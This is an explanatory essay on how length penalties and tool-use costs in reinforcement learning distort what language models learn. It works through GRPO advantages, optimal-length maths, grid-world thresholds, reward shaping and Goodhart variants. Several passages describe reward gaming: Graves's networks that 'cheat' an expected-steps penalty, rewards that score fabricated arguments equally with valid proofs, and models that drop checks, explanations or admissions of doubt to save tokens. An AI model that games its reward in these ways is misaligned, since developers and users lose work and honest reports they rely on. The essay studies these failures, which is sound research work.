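# Goodhart's law in efficiency training: how length penalties and tool-use costs distort what AI models learn

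## What a cost term is and when it distorts behaviour

A cost term is the part of a training reward that penalises an AI model for the resources it uses. Developers add cost terms during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring rule grades the attempts. The most common cost term is a length penalty, which penalises the model for the tokens (words or fragments of words) it writes, because each token takes computing power. Some developers also penalise each tool call, such as a web search or the run of a program. They want the model to do the same work with fewer resources, but training optimises the model against the penalty itself. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it, and here it suggests that the model may cut useful work along with the waste.

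### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes a response one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over every possible next token, so it will usually write different responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning relies on that variation. The training program samples several responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Whether a score counts as high depends on the average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard update as raising the probability of actions with above-average expected reward and lowering the probability of the rest. The developer doesn't have to show the model a good solution, because training makes whatever the high-scoring responses have in common more likely, whether or not the developer intended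 it.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they give a final answer. On mathematics problems, the task reward is typically a score based only on the final answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.

Many studies of cost terms use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own experiments, and gives each response *i* an advantage:

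Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards of the whole group. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO is appealing because it saves memory: it compares each response with the others in its group, whereas older methods train a second network to estimate how well a response should score.

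Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the group size. Some software divides by one less, which would give advantages of ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate varies with this convention.) If all four responses had been correct, every reward would equal the mean and each advantage would be zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

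In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct response contains 300 tokens of necessary algebra and 1,500 tokens of repetition, the update reinforces all 1,800 equally. The algorithm has no information about which passage led to the score, so it can separate useful passages from useless ones only statistically, over many responses that contain them in different proportions.

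### Adding a price for effort

When training rewards only correct answers, a correct answer in 50 tokens gets the same score as one in 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, so nothing discourages the longer answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models answer trivial problems at tens or even hundreds of times the length that ordinary models need, for a marginal gain. It also reports that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks, and then declines.

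*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) lists reasons for a developer to care about how many tokens a model generates: the cost of serving the model, the user's wait, and carbon emissions. It adds that a company with a wasteful model may have to sell at a loss to match a competitor. Long responses also take disproportionately more compute, because the attention mechanism compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so its total computation grows with the square of the length. Tool calls add fees to outside services and time spent waiting for results.

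The usual remedy is to subtract something from the reward:

reward = task reward − price × cost

Cost is a count of resources, such as tokens or calls. The price is the weight on that count, and it fixes how much task reward one unit of cost is worth. A plain version that Lee and colleagues tested is *c* − 0.3 × *ℓ*/*L*, where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *ℓ* is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and *L* is the maximum allowed. If *L* is 8,000, then 2,000 tokens cost 0.075 and 6,000 tokens cost 0.225. Applied to four responses like those above, the charge has this effect:

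| Response | Tokens | Advantage without cost term | Reward with cost term | Advantage with cost term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 2,000 | +1.00 | 0.925 | +1.14 |
| Correct, long | 6,000 | +1.00 | 0.775 | +0.84 |
| Wrong, short | 2,000 | −1.00 | −0.075 | −0.84 |
| Wrong, long | 6,000 | −1.00 | −0.225 | −1.14 |

Both correct responses still get reinforcement, but the short one gets about a third more. Over thousands of updates, the model drifts towards answers that are correct and brief. The table doesn't show what the extra 4,000 tokens contained. They may have been the same calculation done three times, or a check that would have caught an error on a different attempt.

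Commercial developers train this way too. Meta said of its reasoning model Muse Spark that "our RL training maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Meta's Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence*. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark needed about 59 million tokens to complete a composite of ten benchmarks, compared with about 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 116 million for GPT-5.4. Muse Spark scored 52 on that composite, against 53 for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.4. The three models differ in too many ways to attribute the whole saving, or the lower score, to the penalty. But the article's account of the training run suggests that the penalty had some effect. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then compressed its reasoning under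 the penalty, and then lengthened it again for further gains.

### Goodhart's law and reward misspecification

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies this paper on monetary policy as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *Improving ratings*, a 1997 paper about audit in British universities.

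Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's fits cost terms more closely, because it names the thing that breaks: a correlation that someone observed before anybody acted on it. Reasoning models offer a correlation of just this kind. The survey of large reasoning models notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of thought than correct ones. A developer could easily read that as evidence that length signals floundering and that shorter reasoning would be better reasoning. But the correlation describes models that nobody had charged for length. Once training does charge for it, a model can produce short reasoning by floundering less or by giving up sooner, and the token count cannot distinguish the two. (Later writers have divided the law into variants according to why the correlation fails.)

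In machine learning, the matching idea is reward misspecification, a gap between the reward used in training and what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. No program can compute the developer's true objective, so training uses a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Suppose one correct solution to an engineering problem takes 400 tokens, and another takes 1,200 but also verifies the units. If the developer prefers the verified solution and the reward ranks the shorter one higher, the reward is misspecified.

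A reward should rank every correct response above every wrong one, but that isn't enough, because the model learns from average rewards. With a penalty weight of 0.3, every correct response in Lee and colleagues' formula scores at least 0.7 and every wrong one scores 0 or less. But suppose that one habit yields 90% accuracy at an average of 6,400 tokens, and a hastier one yields 80% at 3,200. With *L* at 8,000 again, the careful habit averages 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 and the hasty one averages 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68, so training favours the hasty habit despite its lower accuracy.

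### Telling a distortion from a trade-off

Whether that outcome is a fault depends on the developer. Somebody who runs a free homework helper for millions of users may gladly give up ten points of accuracy to halve the bill. So a drop in accuracy after efficiency training proves little by itself, and it has three possible explanations:

- **A wanted trade-off.** The developer knew that effort buys accuracy, set the price accordingly, and got the balance that the price implied.
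- **A wrong price.** The count measures the right thing, but its weight does not match what the developer would really give up to save a token.
- **A poor count.** The quantity that the developer charged for is a bad stand-in for waste, so the model can lower it by removing something valuable.

A cost term distorts behaviour only when its weight is wrong or it counts usage poorly. In the example above, the two habits earn equal rewards at a weight of 0.25. A developer who thinks the saving is worth the lost ten points should set the weight higher, and one who disagrees should set it lower. A weight of 0.3 produces a model that suits the homework helper but not a firm that sells engineering calculations.

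Arora and Zanette's results seem to show the kind of trade-off developers want. They penalized only correct responses for length, and they scaled the penalty to the typical length of correct responses to the same prompt, so that hard problems would not be penalized more than easy ones. Adjusting the penalty's weight produced a range of models, from nearly as thorough as the original to much terser. For their model with 7 billion parameters, tokens fell by about half on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH dataset, tokens fell by 30% and accuracy by 1%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, tokens fell by 16% and accuracy rose slightly. A developer can use these results to choose a balance between length and accuracy, but they don't show whether the shorter solutions lost anything else.

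Some cost terms appear to involve no trade-off. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), the researchers trained a model on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task about stories, and subtracted from the reward half the ratio of the response's length to the maximum length. Performance and efficiency both improved. This fits the inverted U if the model started past the peak. The researchers suspected that the same penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing.

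One reason to worry about badly set length penalties is that, according to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), their coefficient and schedule "cannot be determined a priori and are left to trial-and ...". A single penalty can also be right on average but wrong for nearly every problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty ignores differences in difficulty and so may punish long reasoning on the problems that need it. The extreme case is collapse, a training failure in which response length and accuracy both fall sharply.

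Poor counts are harder to spot, partly because token count tracks waste better than it first seems to. Repetition adds nothing to accuracy, so deleting it always raises the reward. Deleting a useful check also saves tokens, but it loses some correct answers, which lowers the task reward. If the task reward covered everything the developer valued and training found the best available behaviour, a sensible penalty would remove the repetition first and leave the check. The count fails when the task reward omits something the developer values. Five hundred tokens that explain a step to a student incur the same penalty as five hundred tokens of rambling, and neither affects whether the final answer is correct, so training has the same reason to delete both.

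This suggests that the two distortions can be told apart by lowering the penalty and seeing whether the lost behaviour returns. Useful checks should return once the penalty per token is low enough, because they increase the task reward. The student's explanation doesn't increase the task reward, so any penalty above zero still discourages it. A low penalty may slow its disappearance, but only a better count or a more complete task reward would train the model to keep it.

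A cost term can count something narrower than tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production language model whose developers penalised "reflection-trigger" words, which are typical of a model reasoning aloud, in tasks where they did not belong. Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per thousand characters fell much less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21, so a good part of the drop probably came from shorter responses. The penalty worked as its developers intended, but a word list is a loose measure of second-guessing. A model could reduce the penalty by reflecting less, or by reflecting just as much in words that aren't on the list.

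Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) drew a similar distinction before reasoning models existed, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, managing an epidemic, dosing insulin, and playing an Atari game. They used "misweighting" for a reward that contains the right goals in the wrong proportions, as when a cost term has the wrong weight, and "ontological" for a reward that captures a goal through the wrong quantity, as a poor count does. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was high average speed. Small models slowed the main road a little to let cars merge. Larger models stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the main road fast but left some passengers stuck on the ramp.

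By their tally, the true reward dropped under three of the four ontological faults and one of the four misweightings. The ninth fault, a reward that covered only part of the road network, also did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish that poor counts are more dangerous than poor weights, and longer training with an underweighted penalty in the Atari game eventually lowered the true reward too. Still, given the traffic result, a count that looks harmless in tests on small models may fail once a more capable model finds an easier way to lower it.

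### The objection that compute is a real cost

Goodhart's law arguably doesn't apply to token penalties, because the law concerns proxies and each token is a real expense that uses electricity and makes the user wait. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* takes a related position. It proposes replacing arbitrary penalties with a more faithful measure of cost, by training a model to reduce its errors as much as possible per unit of real time. Leaving cost out of the reward can also cause problems. In Pan and colleagues' insulin simulation, the faulty reward tracked the patient's health risk but ignored the expense of treatment, and it led to a worse result on the true objective. A reward for correct answers alone is misspecified in the same way if the developer also cares about the expense of running the model.

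I think much of this is right, and it is why a wanted trade-off does not count as a distortion.

 

Developers who add a length penalty usually want less waste rather than less work. The token count measures the bill accurately, but it is only a proxy for waste because it also includes useful tokens.

The penalty weights in published experiments are also hard to interpret as real compute costs. Lee and colleagues' 0.3 and the narrative study's 0.5 are round numbers tied to a maximum length. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a weight of 0.3 makes 1,000 tokens worth 0.0375 of a correct answer. If those tokens cost the developer one cent, the formula values a correct answer at about 27 cents. That might suit a quiz app but would be absurdly low for a structural calculation, even though the electricity would cost the same in both cases. The penalty can therefore reflect the real cost of compute only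 if the developer also knows the value of the work, which no meter measures.

The objection is strongest when the task reward measures nearly everything that matters, as in a competition problem where the only output is a number. It is weaker for a coding agent whose users rely on tests and explanations that the reward doesn't measure. Even if the developer sets the penalty for each token equal to its actual cost, training can still teach the agent to leave out the tests.

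## How the price of effort sets the best stopping point

A cost term changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so it would alter a model even if training always found the best behaviour available. The size of the change depends on how fast extra tokens raise accuracy. Suppose that a model's accuracy on a problem follows this curve:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−L/T)

Here L is the number of tokens the model writes and T is the difficulty of the problem, also in tokens. A response succeeds about 63% of the time at length T, 86% at 2T, and 95% at 3T. The curve describes a search in which every token has the same small chance, 1/T, of reaching the solution. Real models don't follow it exactly, and their accuracy can fall when they reason for too long. But the curve captures diminishing returns, and it reflects that extra tokens keep helping for longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Under this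 curve, each extra token slightly raises the chance of success, so without a length penalty the model should write until it reaches the length limit.

### A charge on every response

Now subtract a price p for each token, whether or not the answer is correct:

expected reward = 1 − exp(−L/T) − pL

One more token raises accuracy by exp(−L/T)/T, a gain that shrinks as the response grows, and it always costs p. The model should stop when the gain has fallen to the price. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives the best length:

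L = T ln(1/(pT))

At that length, exp(−L/T) equals pT, so accuracy is 1 − pT. The failure rate of a perfectly trained model is therefore pT, the price times the difficulty.

With p = 0.0001, the penalty for 10,000 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. This p is a little under three times the value in Lee and colleagues' formula at a limit of 8,000 tokens. The best length for an easy problem with T = 200 is about 782 tokens, and the model solves it 98% of the time. For a harder problem with T = 4,000, the best length is about 3,665 tokens and the success rate is 60%. Above T = 10,000, the penalty for even the first token exceeds the reward it is expected to add, so the best length is zero and the model makes no attempt.

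The best length rises with difficulty up to T = 3,679 and then falls. For a problem with T = 8,000, it is 1,785 tokens, about half the best length for T = 4,000, and the success rate is 20%. Short responses to hard problems are optimal under this reward, though a developer might mistake them for a training failure.

Accuracy on hard problems is also much more sensitive to the price. If the developer doubles it to 0.0002, accuracy falls from 98% to 96% at T = 200 and from 60% to 20% at T = 4,000. On a benchmark where nine in ten problems are easy, average accuracy would fall only from about 94% to 88%, hiding the 40-point drop on hard problems.

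Whether this counts as a distortion again depends on whether the price matches what the developer values. Keeping accuracy at 98% for T = 4,000 would require cutting the price to a twentieth and using about 15,650 tokens per response. This is one argument for adjusting the price to the problem. *Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that a uniform length penalty often lowers accuracy in real models.

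The example also assumes that the model can't tell whether it has already found the answer when it picks a length. If it could recognise a correct solution and stop at once, every further token would have the same chance of success, however many came before it. The best policy would then be to continue until the problem is solved if T is below 10,000, and otherwise not to start. That cutoff is the same as without self-checking. At T = 4,000, the model would use 4,000 tokens on average and solve every problem, given enough room. Reliable self-checking would therefore add about 335 tokens on average and eliminate the 40% failure rate.

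### A charge on correct responses only

With a correct-only penalty, the kind that Arora and Zanette used, a wrong answer earns zero whatever its length. The expected reward becomes:

expected reward = (1 − exp(−L/T)) × (1 − pL)

A failed attempt now costs nothing. Any length between 0 and 10,000 tokens has a positive expected reward, while writing nothing earns zero, so giving up is never the best choice. Writing x for L/T, the best length satisfies

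exp(x) + x = 1 + 1/(pT)

This equation has no tidy formula as its solution, but a computer can solve it for any difficulty. At the same price of 0.0001, the two charges compare as follows:

| Difficulty (T) | Best length, charge on every response | Accuracy | Best length, correct-only charge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 782 | 98% | 771 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 90% | 2,177 | 89% |
| 4,000 | 3,665 | 60% | 3,760 | 61% |
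| 8,000 | 1,785 | 20% | 4,302 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0% | 4,701 | 21% |

The choice between the two charges hardly matters for easy and middling problems. The correct-only charge is slightly stricter on the easy ones, because a token that turns a failure into a success also makes the whole response subject to the charge. The difference is large at the bottom of the table, where T = 20,000. Under the correct-only charge, the model still writes about 4,700 tokens and succeeds about 21% of the time, whereas the ordinary charge would make it quit.

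The model could do much better than 21%. It would need about 46,000 tokens to reach a 90% success rate on that problem, but under this reward a correct answer of that length would score −3.6. The best length never exceeds 5,000 tokens, no matter how hard the problem is. When T is very large, accuracy is roughly proportional to length, so the expected reward is proportional to L(1 − pL), which peaks at L = 1/(2p), or 5,000 tokens. The correct-only form removes the reason to give up, but it still reduces effort on hard problems.

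### Thresholds in a grid world

The same effect appears in an older example that doesn't involve language models, from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square in the middle row. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. In the standard version, every square other than an exit subtracts 0.04 from the agent's total, so an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps ends with 0.6.

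A route close to the −1 exit is sometimes shorter, but the agent may slip into that exit. The best policy (the best move from every square) therefore depends on the penalty for each step. The thresholds below come from the third edition, except for the second row, which comes from *Complex decisions*, a set of slides for the chapter.

| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risks. Beside the −1 exit, walk into a wall repeatedly until a slip leads somewhere safe. |
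| 0.0274 to 0.0480 | Take the long way round from the bottom row, but accept a small risk elsewhere. |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit, even past the −1 exit. |
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit. |

Russell and Norvig mention six other optimal policies for other ranges. (The last threshold seems slightly off. Solving the equations for the square beside the −1 exit puts its switch near 1.65, and Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws that square's best move as still towards the +1 exit.)

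The bad exit is worth 2 points less than the good one, so once the penalty per step is large enough, the agent scores higher by taking the bad exit than by continuing to the good one. The equivalent for a reasoning model is submitting an answer that is probably wrong. A harsher penalty for wrong answers delays this but doesn't rule it out. In the accuracy-curve example where every response is penalized for length, scoring a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0 would move the point of giving up from T = 10,000 to T = 20,000.

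The policy changes at thresholds because each fixed policy's score falls in a straight line as the penalty per step rises. The score is the policy's expected reward at the exit minus the penalty per step times its expected number of steps, so policies that take more steps have steeper lines. The best policy at any penalty is the one with the highest line there, so it can change only where two lines cross. The careful and hasty habits in the previous section swapped places at a weight of 0.25 for the same reason. When the model chooses a response length, it has thousands of closely spaced options, so the switches blend into a smooth decline in length.

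As the penalty per step rises, each new best policy takes fewer steps than the one it replaces. It must also earn less task reward, since otherwise it would already have been ahead at the lower penalty. So under perfect training, raising the penalty can never make the best policy more accurate. When a length penalty does improve accuracy, as it did in the study of Flawed Fictions, the model trained without it can't have been optimal. The penalty must have helped training find a better policy, perhaps by discouraging rambling that training on task reward alone was too slow to remove.

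### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

A penalty per step can change the best policy. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner towards its goal. It traces some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lack a particular form.

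Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate one of these bugs with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a bicycle that keeps circling can collect more points than one that arrives. Klassen quotes a similar result from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

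The remedy is to make the agent repay the bonus when it goes back. Ng and colleagues give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add this reward for a move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and when γ = 1, they count in full. The added rewards along a path from s₀ to sₙ then sum to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If all paths end in the same state, they all collect the same extra amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the bicycle example, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, so a loop of two moves reduces the total by 2 points.

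Klassen's slides give a proof that also covers discounting. Under the new reward, the long-run value of every action in state s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

A per-token length penalty does not fit the shaping formula. Suppose the potential of an unfinished response is −p times the number of tokens so far. Each new token then lowers the potential by p, which is exactly the per-token penalty. But the theorem requires every response to finish in a common end state with one fixed potential, say zero. For a response of L tokens, the final step into that state raises the potential from −pL to 0, so the formula adds back the entire penalty. An actual length penalty has no such final correction, so its total, −pL, depends on the length of the response.

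Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward without the potential-based form, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. A penalty per step can still be harmless in a particular case. If every policy took the same number of steps, the penalty would subtract the same amount from each. In the grid world, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the best policy, because no threshold lies between them. But the designer has to know the environment to tell whether a penalty is harmless, and a developer who trains a model on thousands of varied problems usually doesn't have that knowledge.

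The theorem is not an argument against penalizing tokens, because a length penalty has to change the ranking of policies to work. If a model already has the best policy for the task reward and the developer wants shorter answers, a potential-based reward leaves that policy optimal and so can't make the answers shorter. It can only make learning faster.

### The ponder cost

An early penalty on compute in neural networks was the "ponder cost" in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016). A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Graves let the network repeat its computation on an item before moving on, and added a unit that produces a halting value between 0 and 1 at each repetition. The network moves on when these values add up to nearly 1. Its output for the item is the average of the outputs from each repetition, weighted by the halting values.

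Left alone, such a network tends to ponder for as long as it can, so Graves added a charge to the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce:

total loss = prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost sums N + R over all the items, where N is the number of repetitions and R is the share of the halting total left for the last repetition. N changes in whole steps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. R varies smoothly between those steps, so training can reduce it, which pushes the network to halt earlier. The time penalty τ has the same role as p above, though Graves used supervised training with known answers, not reinforcement learning.

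Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of repetitions, but the networks learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and halted much later. This put almost all the weight on the first repetition, so the expected number and the penalty stayed small even though the networks did the full computation. They also made the numbers in their final states much larger so that the first repetition wouldn't dominate the output.

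Even with the better formula, Graves had to choose τ by hand and found the networks quite sensitive to its value. He suggested that developers could choose it in a more principled way if they knew, for example, the relative financial cost of computation and error. *PonderNet* (2021), which proposed a successor method, lists the same sensitivity among the earlier method's weaknesses.

Graves's experiments show how much the effect of a price depends on the task. In one task, a network received 64 numbers, of which between 1 and 64 were non-zero, and had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. Networks without the extra repetitions were wrong almost 40% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the average error was under 5%, and the more successful networks spent more computation on harder inputs. When τ was too high, computation stayed roughly flat as the inputs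 got harder, and the error rate climbed steeply. In a second task, on chains of logical operations, high prices reduced the networks to a single pass per item, and they behaved just like networks without the option of extra repetitions.

On the addition task, by contrast, the networks scored perfectly at every penalty on computation steps that Graves tried, and those with higher penalties needed fewer training examples. At the highest penalties, the networks used about one additional step for each additional digit, which is what an efficient method of long addition should need. The penalty removed only unnecessary steps, because the method with the fewest steps was also a correct one.

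## What theory predicts for qualities the reward leaves out

Graves's addition network only had to produce the right sum, but developers usually want more from a language model. They may value an explanation, a second check of a calculation, or an admission that part of the answer is a guess, and a reward that scores correctness and subtracts for tokens includes none of these. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a lossy compression of the developer's wishes, which gives very different behaviours the same score. For instance, a checker that reads only the final answer can give equal rewards to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Several theories predict what optimisation does to the qualities the reward leaves out.

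### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. Their answer was that most jobs have several parts, and employers can measure only some of them. They cite the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

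Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results assume that how burdensome a worker finds the job depends only on total effort across all tasks. Paying more for one task then draws attention away from the others. They show that a fixed wage can be the employer's best contract. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the same time become harder to measure.

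A language model has no such reluctance to work. Without a penalty term, an extra token below the length limit doesn't lower its reward, so explaining doesn't compete with solving. A per-token penalty makes the two compete, and it matches the economists' assumption exactly, because it depends only on the total number of tokens.

Suppose that a model spends *a* tokens on solving a problem and *b* tokens on explaining the solution. With the accuracy curve from the previous section and a difficulty of 1,000, the reward is:

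reward = 1 − exp(−a/1,000) − p(a + b)

At p = 0.0001, the best *a* is 2,303 tokens, which gives 90% accuracy. The best *b* is zero for any p above zero, as with the student's explanation in the first section.

Now suppose that p is the developer's real cost per token and that an explanation is worth 0.2 × (1 − exp(−b/200)) to the developer. The ideal explanation is then 461 tokens long and worth 0.134 after its cost. Whether the developer should charge for tokens depends on how wasteful the model would be otherwise:

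| Model | Solving tokens | Explaining tokens | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2,303 | 461 | 0.80 |
| Trained with the charge | 2,303 | 0 | 0.67 |
| No charge, mildly wasteful | 4,000 | 461 | 0.72 |
| No charge, very wasteful | 6,000 | 461 | 0.53 |

Below about 4,500 solving tokens, the developer does better with no penalty, the equivalent of the fixed wage. Above that, the penalty is worth having even though it eliminates the explanation.

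Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest designing jobs so that one worker does the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Lee and colleagues' penalty separates tasks in a similar way. It counts only the tokens in the chain of thought, so an explanation in the final answer doesn't add to the penalty. Checking mostly happens in the chain of thought, so it has to improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. Candour fares worse than checking if the penalty covers the whole response, because a sentence admitting that nobody has tested the code on Windows adds tokens and never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

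A conscientious employee might explain the work even when nothing rewards it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract, which people interpret using structures outside the contract. They propose research on AI systems that could interpret rewards in a similar way. A language model may have picked up some of these habits from human writing, but a per-token penalty discourages them whenever they make a response longer.

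### Optimising an incomplete list

The two-task example compares finished policies, not how training reaches them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the process over time. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. A resource limit prevents the optimiser from raising every attribute at once, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

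Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were still higher, the optimiser could improve the proxy further by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes. With a reward that includes only accuracy and brevity, the model therefore ends up giving no explanation, as in the two-task example.

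The second theorem has a more alarming conclusion: true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name. It needs further conditions:

- The optimiser keeps going until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.
- The feasible states above any given utility form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
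- At least one unmentioned attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising a proxy that contained any two of these attributes eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

A length penalty fits this model only in part. The resource limit applies, because each token of explanation makes the response one token longer. But a response can't contain less than zero explanation, and in the two-task example the developer loses at most 0.134 when the explanation disappears completely. The loss from dropping checks can be much larger, if one missed error in a structural calculation makes a bridge collapse. A model could also give false assurances, which would be worse than not mentioning its doubts,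 but assurances use tokens too, so a length penalty alone favours leaving out both.

Training also stops far short of complete optimisation, because developers run a limited number of updates and many add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A third theorem covers such small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by spending slightly more of the resource on it. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the starting point, and weighs them as the person does, every gain in the proxy near that point also raises true utility.

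So the starting point matters as much as the distance from it. If the model in the example begins with 1,000 tokens of explanation, the last ones are worth less than they cost, and trimming helps the developer until 461 remain. If it begins with 200, trimming does harm from the first token, and a shorter training run only makes the harm smaller. (Strictly, accuracy has to pass the same test as brevity. A model that already spends too long on solving would fail it, because it could turn useful explanation into nearly useless extra solving and still raise its accuracy slightly.)

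The third theorem also assumes efficiency, meaning that the optimiser reduces an attribute the reward leaves out only to increase one it includes. Basic GRPO does not guarantee this, since it can reinforce a response that drops its explanation but keeps its repetition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, without this assumption, the best worst-case strategy is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

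Their two remedies are to hold the unmentioned attributes constant and to revise the proxy at regular intervals. A developer could apply the second by reading sampled responses during training and changing the reward once useful explanations start getting shorter.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Competition for resources is one of several ways a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the relationship between a measure and a goal.

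Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Under a length penalty, a correct response may be short because its method was efficient or because an early guess happened to be right, and training reinforces both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the size of the effect when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed. If efficiency and luck vary equally, and a response is 1,000 tokens shorter than average, only 500 of those tokens are expected to come from efficiency. Every inexact measure has this effect, but when the errors are of this kind, a higher score still means a better result on average.

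Over-optimising a measure is more dangerous when the gap between the measure and the goal has a longer tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this tail determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). Skipping a check can't save more tokens than the length of the response, but the harm from skipping it, though usually zero, is occasionally enormous. That is the kind of gap that should worry a developer.

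In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Among responses of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, shorter ones may well be more accurate. But at 200 tokens the model may not have room to carry out the calculation, and nobody could predict this from the pattern among longer responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that such sharp changes make extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

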